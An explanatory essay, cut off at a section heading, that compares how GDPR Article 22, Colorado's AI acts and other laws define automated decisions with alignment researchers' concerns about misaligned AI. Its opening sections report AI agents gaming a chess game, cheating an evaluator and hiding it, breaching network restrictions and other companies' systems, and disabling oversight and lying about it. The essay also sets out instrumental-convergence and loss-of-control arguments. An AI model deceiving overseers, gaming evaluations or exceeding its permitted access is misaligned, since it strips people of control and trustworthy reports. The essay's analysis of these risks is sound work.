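# How legal definitions of automated decisions compare with the risks of misaligned AI

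## What the laws define and what alignment researchers fear

Governments have begun to regulate decisions that machines make or help make. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that software takes with no meaningful human involvement. Colorado and California have rules on software that shapes decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A US Department of Defense directive governs weapons that can select and engage targets once someone has activated them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems intended for certain uses. The newest rules, in the EU, California and New York, apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models that developers train with very large amounts of computation.

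AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also worry about what machines decide. They fear misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and may conceal this or resist correction. A formula that scores loan applications and an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment both count as "automated", and people call both "autonomous". It is unclear whether a legal definition written for the formula covers the agent, or whether it should.

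### Definitions as triggers

A legal definition, unlike a scientific one, helps determine whether a law applies in a particular case. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) starts from a law's scope, which covers what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. Legislators usually settle the "what" with one clause that names the thing the law applies to and another that defines the name. The law's duties apply only when the facts of a case meet that definition, however dangerous the system may be.

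Legal triggers also affect how companies behave, because a company that wants to avoid the duties can change the fact that triggers them. If the duties apply only when no human is involved, the easy way to avoid them is to add a human and leave the software unchanged.

Drafters choose a trigger with some harm in mind, and those harms differ considerably between laws. Article 22 of the GDPR responds to unfair treatment and to the indignity of being judged by a machine without another person considering the case. The state rules also address unfairness. The Pentagon's directive addresses unintended attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the AI Act's overall objective as protecting fundamental rights and safety, with a system of checks that legislators modelled on EU product safety law. This model treats an unsafe AI system somewhat like an unsafe product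 such as a lift. Only the frontier rules mainly target catastrophe, and they overlap most with alignment research.

### Three properties and the loss of control

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains its behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in frontier models, describes an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told AI agents to win against a chess engine. Some agents that were losing manipulated the game and disabled their opponent. The aim of winning explains those moves, whereas the rules of chess do not. People who deploy an agent usually want it to be goal-directed, but this becomes a problem when the goal is the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was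 always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well but had learned the wrong destination.

Deception means that a system causes someone to believe something false because this serves its goal. In one case from the same report, a game-playing AI told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It is unclear whether this fits the definition, because the excuse may have served to keep the player's trust, or the system may have reproduced what people typically type in game chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by defining deception through its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. That is easier to observe, but it leaves out the link to a goal, which is much of what alignment researchers care about. Whether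 anyone can define and measure the stricter notion well enough for a court is a separate dispute.

Oversight evasion is behaviour that keeps people from seeing, correcting or stopping what a system does. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about this when confronted. The result shows that models can do this under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use, because the prompt strongly encouraged the behaviour and the oversight wasn't real.

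These properties interest researchers because together they might lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The argument connecting goal-directedness to this outcome is called instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues, roughly, that whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better if it has more resources, stays in operation and keeps others from interfering, so an agent that pursues its goal strongly enough will tend to seek all of these. This can happen without anyone giving the agent a desire for power. If its goal conflicts with what people want, their attempts to correct it become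 another obstacle, which the agent can get around through deception and oversight evasion, and these also make the problem take longer to notice.

The argument depends on more than a bad goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and permissions to do damage. A misaligned model is less dangerous in a customer service chat than on a cloud account where it can rent its own servers. Uuk and colleagues separate alignment from control for a similar reason. An aligned system stays controllable, but good enough safeguards may also let people keep control of a misaligned one.

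Another route requires none of the three properties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people have ceded control without any system having taken it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of process passive loss of control and describes it as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions. Like Uuk and colleagues, the report leaves it out of its main analysis. This omission matters for the comparison with law because rules on automated decisions about loans or jobs bear directly on how much control people hand over, while they have little to do with an agent that deceives its developers.

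Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties relevant to the active route and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the most assessments, with seven, but no study of any property scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found only early signs of the relevant capabilities. It also reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could result in human extinction.

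*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts under the United Nations, describes an incident outside the laboratory literature. Between May and July 2026, during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, AI agents got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and compromised some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, but people did stop the activity, so this was not a full loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, nevertheless argued in the panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that a misaligned goal,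 the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system, and that misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that framing and see a failure of corporate and environmental oversight instead. They think talk of misalignment turns a matter of company liability into a technical mystery. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since the panel's own press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Both accounts can be true of the same events, because the agents pursued goals nobody wanted and better containment would have held them. The disagreement matters for anyone drafting a definition, because the panel's account points to a trigger based on the system's behaviour, while Tucker, Dignum and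 Ericson's points to one based on the company's conduct.

### Four meanings of autonomy

Much of the confusion between lawyers and alignment researchers comes from the word "autonomy", which has at least four meanings. It appears in the AI Act's definition of an AI system, in Pentagon policy and in nearly every paper on AI agents.

"Automated" can mean that no human takes part in a decision. Schuett quotes a definition of this kind from the EU's data protection authorities: "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement". Very simple software can meet this definition. Suppose a bank clerk types in an application, it is refused under a fixed formula, and the refusal goes out by post. The formula runs only when the clerk starts it and stops after one result, with no choices to make along the way.

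"Automated" can mean that a system runs without intervention. A fraud monitor, for example, may scan card payments for months using rules its designers fixed, with nobody touching it. It passes each suspicious payment to an analyst, so a human still makes every decision.

Autonomy can also mean that the system chooses its own means, or even its own goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) distinguishes three cases: a human sets both the goal and the means, a human sets the goal and the AI picks the means, or the AI picks both. An assistant that works out its own plan, waits for approval before each step and drops the plan on request is autonomous only in this sense.

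Lastly, the word can mean that a system resists correction. Even crude malware can do this, though it sounds like a feature of very advanced AI. For example, a remote-access program can reinstall itself whenever the computer's owner deletes it, even if an intruder types every command and so makes the decisions, intervenes constantly and sets the goals and the means.

AI agents tend to have autonomy in several of these senses at once. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude picked the stock and set the prices with limited human oversight, so it had a fair amount of autonomy in the first three senses. It had almost none in the last sense, at least towards its customers, because employees could talk it into steep discounts. The agents in the OpenAI incident also chose their own means,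 but they bypassed restrictions and tried to hide that they had done so.

Carro and Lagnado tested which differences matter to ordinary people. Their participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its human user had each caused the loss. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the AI scored about 80 and the user 51. The ratings did not change significantly further when the AI also chose the goal. These results reflect people's intuitions about invented stories and do not measure danger. They suggest that who chooses the means matters a lot when people assign responsibility. A definition based only on whether a human is present would not capture this.

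The four meanings also differ in how a regulator could check them. An inspector can often learn from a company's procedures whether a person takes part in a decision, but it is harder to tell whether that person's involvement is meaningful. Resistance to correction may appear only when someone tries to correct the system, and a system that evades oversight could behave well only while it is being inspected.

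### A yardstick for legal definitions

Schuett draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice.

| A definition should be | In plain words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the law's objective | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | It takes in the cases that belong under the law | Effectiveness |
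| Precise | People can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | It follows natural language, and non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information people typically have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

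Schuett does not claim that the list is complete, and applying it requires partly subjective judgements. Over- and under-inclusiveness matter most here because they concern how well a definition fits a risk. A law covering systems that achieve goals in the world would have both problems. It would include harmless game-playing programs, but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. The same failure makes the car dangerous.

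The requirements also conflict with one another. Schuett finds that definitions based on capability can be precise but still cover far too much. For example, a definition based on the ability to physically manipulate surroundings would include both industrial robots and vending machines. Definitions based on goals tend to be imprecise because "goal" is about as hard to define as "intelligence". Schuett proposes combining several elements, such as a use and a technique, so that each narrows the other. This makes a definition less over-inclusive, but each element adds a condition that a dangerous system might not meet.

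A law need not cover a risk it was not written to address. Schuett's criteria support this point because they measure a legal definition against the objective of its law. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, is not defective for missing an agent that deceives its evaluators but makes no decisions about individuals. This defence holds for the older laws taken individually, but it is weaker for rules that explicitly address loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) counts the EU AI Act and California's frontier law, SB 53, among the frameworks with an explicit loss-of-control component. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible sources of the risk. Such rules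 fall short of their own objectives if they miss a deceptive agent.

Schuett suggests that policymakers could also use an existing legal trigger, the absence of human involvement, to address certain risks from loss of control. Anyone who uses it for that purpose has to show that it fits. Each definition should therefore be judged separately against the harm its drafters had in mind and against misalignment. If it falls short only on misalignment, the gap is in the law as a whole, and another law might fill it better.

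The laws differ in what they treat as the source of danger. For the GDPR, it is the absence of a human; for the US state laws, a machine's influence on important decisions; for the Pentagon, the selection of a target; for the AI Act's high-risk rules, the intended use; and for the frontier laws, the model itself. Defenders and critics of these laws disagree about whether a human reviewer reduces the risk, whether anyone can measure goal-directedness and deception well enough for legal use, and whether the law should define AI systems by how they pursue goals.

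## Decisions made without a human: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR rests on the view that machine decisions are dangerous when they seriously affect a person and no human is accountable for them. That view dates back to at least 1978, when French law barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on a computer-generated profile. The law also barred public offices and private bodies from basing decisions that involved such an assessment solely on a profile. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to all member states, and the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept most of the directive's wording.

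The first argument for involving a human is that a fixed rule can weigh only the facts its designers thought to ask for. Someone who missed three loan payments while in hospital gets the same score as someone who simply didn't pay, unless the form asks about hospital stays. A loan officer can listen to the explanation and decide that the usual rule makes no sense in this case. Even if the officer refuses the loan, the applicant can ask why, and a judge can question the officer. Without such a person, the programmer, the data supplier and the manager who bought the software can each blame the others.

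Scale makes this worse, because a faulty formula harms everyone in the same position, not just the applicants who come to one prejudiced clerk's desk, and can go on doing so for years if nobody looks at individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best example. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records, spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, and demanded money back from people whose reports did not match the average. The scheme largely stopped officials from checking mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records, and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had irregular work and had reported their earnings correctly.

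Robodebt only partly supports the argument. Officials had received legal advice that averaging had no proper basis, so a reviewer ordered to apply the average would have reached the same wrong figure. A human reviewer helps when they can look beyond the record and are free to act on what they find. The harmful calculation was a simple division, so the case also shows that the danger depends little on sophisticated technology.

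### What the article covers

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only if a case meets all of these conditions.

Article 22 applies only to decisions, so it does not cover a prediction that nobody uses. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU's Court of Justice reads the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, in circumstances described below.

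Article 22 applies only to decisions made by automated processing alone, but the software need not be AI. In their 2018 joint guidelines on the article, the EU's data protection authorities give a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making. Such decisions often involve profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, but the article does not require it.

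Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under the guidelines, legal effects include having a contract cancelled or being denied a housing benefit or citizenship. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, a job, health services or a university place. Most targeted advertising does not have such effects, but the authorities allowed for exceptions, such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

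Finally, the effects must fall on an identified or identifiable human being. If software refuses credit to a corporation or cuts a server off from a network, Article 22 does not apply, however serious the mistake.

A decision that meets all these conditions can still be lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human usually gets involved only after a complaint, and people who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

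The wording of Article 22(1) suggests a right that people must invoke. Data protection authorities nevertheless treated it in their guidelines as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice has since adopted the same reading. A company therefore breaks the rule if it takes a decision covered by the article without a valid exception, whether or not anyone objects.

### How much human involvement is enough

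Under the guidelines, a decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee press "confirm" after each automated refusal, as a literal reading of "solely" might allow. Human involvement is meaningful, and takes a decision outside Article 22, only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The authorities also expect companies to record how far humans take part and at what stage.

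The standard was tested in a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees on a specialist risk team then investigated and decided. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, in one of three judgments on Uber and its rival Ola. The appeal court concluded that the human contribution was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nothing indicated that anyone had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them.

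The case was decided on Uber's failure to show that the humans in its process had exercised judgement, although it could describe their role. Requiring evidence of judgement makes the test harder to game than a simple check for a person's presence. It also takes more work to apply, because an inspector has to find out what reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software. Some of this is recorded, but a low rate of disagreement could mean either that the reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the software is usually right.

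The standard has another weakness that the drafters of the 1995 directive partly foresaw. In a 1992 memorandum, the European Commission warned that a computer's output can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Yet the article the Commission was defending applied only when no human decided. A conscientious reviewer with full authority who trusts the software too much probably satisfies the guidelines, so Article 22 does not apply. Article 22 does not itself require anyone to supervise software, unlike the AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems.

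### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving such a score. When OQ asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

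If the Court had accepted that argument, the applicant would have had nobody to turn to. The bank could have said that Article 22 did not apply because a member of its staff had made the decision, and that it could not explain a score someone else had calculated. The agency could have explained the score but would have had no duty as a decision-maker to do so. The Court held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

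After SCHUFA, investigators can no longer stop once they find a human at the end of the process, because the real decision may have come earlier, in another company's software. The judgment plausibly extends to firms that rank job applicants or flag suspected benefit fraud, provided that their customers rely on the output heavily enough. Relying on it in "almost every instance" qualifies, but the Court set no threshold, so a lender that follows a score in 70 per cent of cases could argue either way. The company that calculates the score may not know how its customers use it.

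The ruling did not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The Court left it to the German judges to examine whether national law provided one, but expressed serious doubts about the German provision.

Once a score counts as a decision, the person can demand an explanation, because the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. The Court interpreted this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found insufficient creditworthiness. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A complex formula is not enough, since hardly anyone could understand it, but it may be enough to tell the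 person how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs those secrets against the person's right to an explanation.

The owner of a scoring formula can meet this duty fairly easily by changing the income figure and running the calculation again. The same method works to some extent on a large language model, but asking the model why it rejected someone is riskier, because its answer may be plausible but not describe the procedure it applied. This is one of the few places where the law on automated decisions is relevant to the problem of deception. The duty requires a true account of how the system reached its result, so a company does not meet it by passing on the model's own explanation unchecked.

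### Rewriting the rule in London and Brussels

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament took this reading from the authorities' guidance and put it into statute. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify.

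The Act also reversed the default, so British organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. Supporters can argue that the right to challenge a decision protects people better than a prohibition with many exceptions. But protection then depends even more on people complaining.

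The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft for the member states' governments, reproduces the proposed wording. The proposal would replace the right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a sentence allowing such decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision.

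That last point accounts for most of the practical change. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A human can decide almost any loan application, so on a strict reading the contract exception would hardly ever apply. The Commission said its change would provide legal certainty, and lenders do face real uncertainty here. But the condition also gives companies a reason to keep people involved, and the proposal would weaken it. The new opening sentence probably matters less. "Only where" still amounts to a prohibition with exceptions, although dropping the word "right" might encourage some courts to interpret it more in companies' favour.

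The governments at first appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 from their February compromise text, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal and called the article one of the GDPR's "key safeguards".

On 17 April the Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs its negotiations, circulated a new version, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This version kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions and the framing as a right, as several governments had requested, but it brought back the looser contract exception through recital 38, one of the introductory passages that guide interpretation. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and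 of the Council* (2026), followed the same approach. Its recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

| Text | Starting point | Decisions needed for a contract |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force since 2018 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice treats as a prohibition | Allowed if necessary; the 2018 guidelines read this strictly |
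| UK Act of 2025 | General permission with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | No special exception needed in most cases |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission only in three listed cases | Allowed even if a human could decide |
| Council draft, June 2026 | A right with the same three exceptions | Allowed even if a human could decide |

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The public argument was mostly about issues other than Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, a summary for a privacy professionals' association, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention the article. The June draft is therefore the better guide to the governments' intentions on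 Article 22, though they may have adjusted it since. The European Parliament must settle its own position before the two can negotiate. Rudl gave February as the expected date, but *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. The existing Article 22 stays in force until Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

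The Commission's proposal and the June draft both keep the words "based solely on automated processing". They change when a company may make a decision without a human, but not which cases the article covers, so the article would match the risks of misaligned AI to the same extent under either version.

### What regulators make of AI agents

Data protection authorities have begun to consider AI agents, so far mostly by applying existing concepts. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it expects agents to increase automated decision-making as they take over more complex tasks, and stressed that the organisations deploying them remain responsible for complying with the law. It also warned that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly, give it more personal data than it needs, or lose track of who is responsible when several firms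 supply parts of the system. In February, Spain's data protection authority issued guidance that took a similar position on responsibility. The Dutch authority warned people the same month not to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on systems that hold sensitive data, mainly because of its security flaws.

These concerns are sensible, and alignment researchers share some of them, including those about broad permissions and unclear goals. But the regulators treat the agent as a tool that processes data for somebody, so the agent's own aims matter only in how they affect the data and the people it describes.

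Agents also make it harder to identify where a decision was made. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to go through 800 applications and prepare notes on the best 20. The recruiter reads the notes carefully, interviews ten people and hires one. Human involvement looks meaningful for those 20 applicants. But no person reviewed the other 780 applications, which the agent eliminated at some point in a long series of searches and summaries, perhaps because it failed to open an attachment. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the agent's selection is itself a solely automated decision, since the recruiter relied on it completely for those 780 applicants. A company that thinks of the agent as a research assistant could easily miss this.

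### How well the test fits

Article 22 serves its own purpose reasonably well. It covers harmful decisions made by crude software, and the courts have closed the most obvious loopholes. Its main gap is decisions where a human reviewer has real authority but defers too much to the software.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on what role a human played in a decision and how the decision affected a person. The test does not cover how the system reached its result or what it was trying to achieve, which matter for misalignment. A fixed formula that refuses loans falls under Article 22 even though it has no goals, deceives nobody and stops when someone switches it off. The test would be far too broad as a definition of dangerous AI, but that is not a fault in a law about fair treatment.

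Deception can even take a case out of the article's reach. An agent might recommend which benefit claims to reject and leave out evidence that would change the reviewer's mind. If the reviewer is competent, has the authority to disagree and reads the whole file the agent prepared, the human involvement appears meaningful. A court could still find that the reviewer never considered all the relevant data, or apply SCHUFA and treat the recommendation as the decision, but somebody would first have to discover the omission. The test for meaningful human involvement works best when the software is passive and any deception would come from the company.

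Article 22 does not cover an agent that makes no decision about a person. The agents in the OpenAI incident targeted computer systems and an evaluator, rather than deciding whether someone got a loan or a job. If they reached personal data, the GDPR's rules on security and data breaches could apply, as they would after an intrusion by a human hacker.

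## Machine influence on important decisions: US state laws

Article 22 generally stops applying once a competent person makes the decision. Colorado's two acts, by contrast, apply when software has enough influence on a consequential decision (one about a job, a home, a loan or another listed matter), even if a person signs off. California's privacy regulator began with a similar test and then largely dropped it. New York City's similar law has been in force longer and provides most of the evidence on what happens when companies judge their own software's influence.

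### The case for regulating influence

A person can have full authority over a decision and still let software determine most of it. Suppose a letting agency's staff normally accept 70 of every 100 applicants. The agency then buys a tool that marks some applicants as "elevated risk", and staff accept only 30 of every 100 otherwise similar applicants with that mark. Staff read every file and may ignore the mark, but it still leads them to reject 40 more of every 100 such applicants. Having a person sign the refusal doesn't correct the error if the tool has mistaken an applicant for someone who was once evicted.

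Software can also shape a decision before the reviewer sees it, as the recruiter's agent did by eliminating 780 applications. A ranking that puts an application on page nine and a default answer that the reviewer has to change have a similar effect.

An influence test also removes the incentive to add a human reviewer and leave the software unchanged, because the company has the same duties with or without one. This fits with discrimination law, which can hold an employer liable for biased hiring whether the bias came from a manager, a written test or a formula.

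The main objection to an influence test is that it covers too much. Nearly every office decision now involves some software, and people notified about all of it will probably stop reading the notices. The incentive argument also has a downside, because a company that gets no legal credit for careful human review has less reason to pay for it. The test therefore needs a threshold, and the state rules differ mainly in where they set it.

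### Colorado's two thresholds

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) put its main duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems, which make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is "capable of altering the outcome". This threshold is low, because even a score that a landlord looks at and disregards probably counts if it could have changed the landlord's mind.

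Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that it is no longer enough that the output could affect the outcome.

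The meaning of "affect" is less clear. The act lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways of affecting an outcome, along with anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision. This suggests that a score only has to play a real part in the process. On a stricter reading, the score must change the outcome, so a company could defend itself by saying that the landlord would have refused the applicant anyway. The difference matters because nobody can rerun a single decision without the score. A company could estimate the average effect by hiding scores from some of its reviewers, but the act does not require this.

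Colorado's Attorney General may clarify the phrase through rules with presumptions, examples and objective indicators, but the act requires rules only on the explanations people receive and on their rights to correction and review. The deadline for the required rules is 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, so companies may have to apply the threshold before they have official guidance on it.

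Neither act exempts a decision just because a human approved it. The 2026 act's definition of "meaningful human review" is demanding. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. But this review is a remedy that people can request after an adverse outcome, and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act offered human review on appeal wherever it was technically feasible, which gave companies less room to refuse because of cost.

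Human review could still affect whether the act applies. ZwillGen suggests that a company might fall outside the act if a reviewer checks every output against the underlying information and exercises independent judgement, because the system might then not materially influence the result. That reading seems fair, but a company would find it hard to prove that its reviewers were not influenced by a score they had already seen.

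### Which tools Colorado leaves out

The 2026 act covers more kinds of technology than the 2024 act it replaced, but excludes more uses. The 2024 act applied to AI systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The 2026 act applies to any technology that computes an output from personal data to help someone make a decision about an individual, so a fixed formula that adds up points can qualify.

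Both acts exclude calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and similar tools. Under the 2024 act, a tool lost this exclusion if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act drops that condition, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning. The 2026 act also excludes advertising, content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention. An identity check that wrongly denies a customer access to a bank account may therefore fall outside the act.

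The exclusion for tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review is harder to justify. A summary that omits a good reference can damage an application as much as a low score, and it gives the reader no number to question. Another clause seems to address this problem, because it excludes summarising with ADMT only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the outcome. It is unclear how the two clauses interact.

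The act also covers some of the listed subjects only in part. Health care is a listed subject, but most of the act does not apply to health-care providers operating in Colorado, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business.

### What Colorado gave up, and why

Colorado cut the duties in its AI law more than it narrowed the conditions under which they apply. The 2024 act required developers and deployers, the companies that use the systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems they used. If they discovered discrimination, they had 90 days to report it to the Attorney General.

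The new act contains none of these duties. Deployers must instead tell people that they use covered technology, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and offer human review and correction of wrong data. They must also keep records for three years. Developers must give deployers information about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes a shift from preventing discrimination to notice and disclosure.

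This is a loss because bias is usually visible only across many decisions. A rejected applicant who receives a good explanation still sees only one rejection, whereas an annual assessment could have shown that the tool rejected twice as many people from one neighbourhood. Discrimination remains unlawful, but victims have to find out that there was a pattern before the law can help them. The new act requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers, and it voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of ADMT. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, believes companies should review their vendor contracts immediately because of the change to these clauses.

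Supporters presented the rewrite as a workable compromise. Robert Rodriguez and James Coleman, who sponsored the bill and introduced it in committee, had the backing of a working group that Governor Polis convened. Reed Smith (2026) reports testimony that the group had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the text. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had already used the words "materially influence" in its own draft. Representatives of a disability coalition and the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, testified for the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). The bill therefore had support beyond industry, though some advocates may have feared that the alternative was no law.

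The federal government added to the pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws as one sign of the wider concern about overregulation that led to the rewrite. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

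xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also challenged the 2024 act in federal court before its postponed start date of 30 June 2026. Accounts of what followed differ somewhat. Brightmine reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a commitment by Attorney General Phillip Weiser not to enforce the original law over the summer. The pause mattered because the replacement does not take effect until January 2027, which left a gap of six months. The rewrite also removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the executive order had attacked, so the new act offers federal opponents a smaller target.

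### California's return to the absent human

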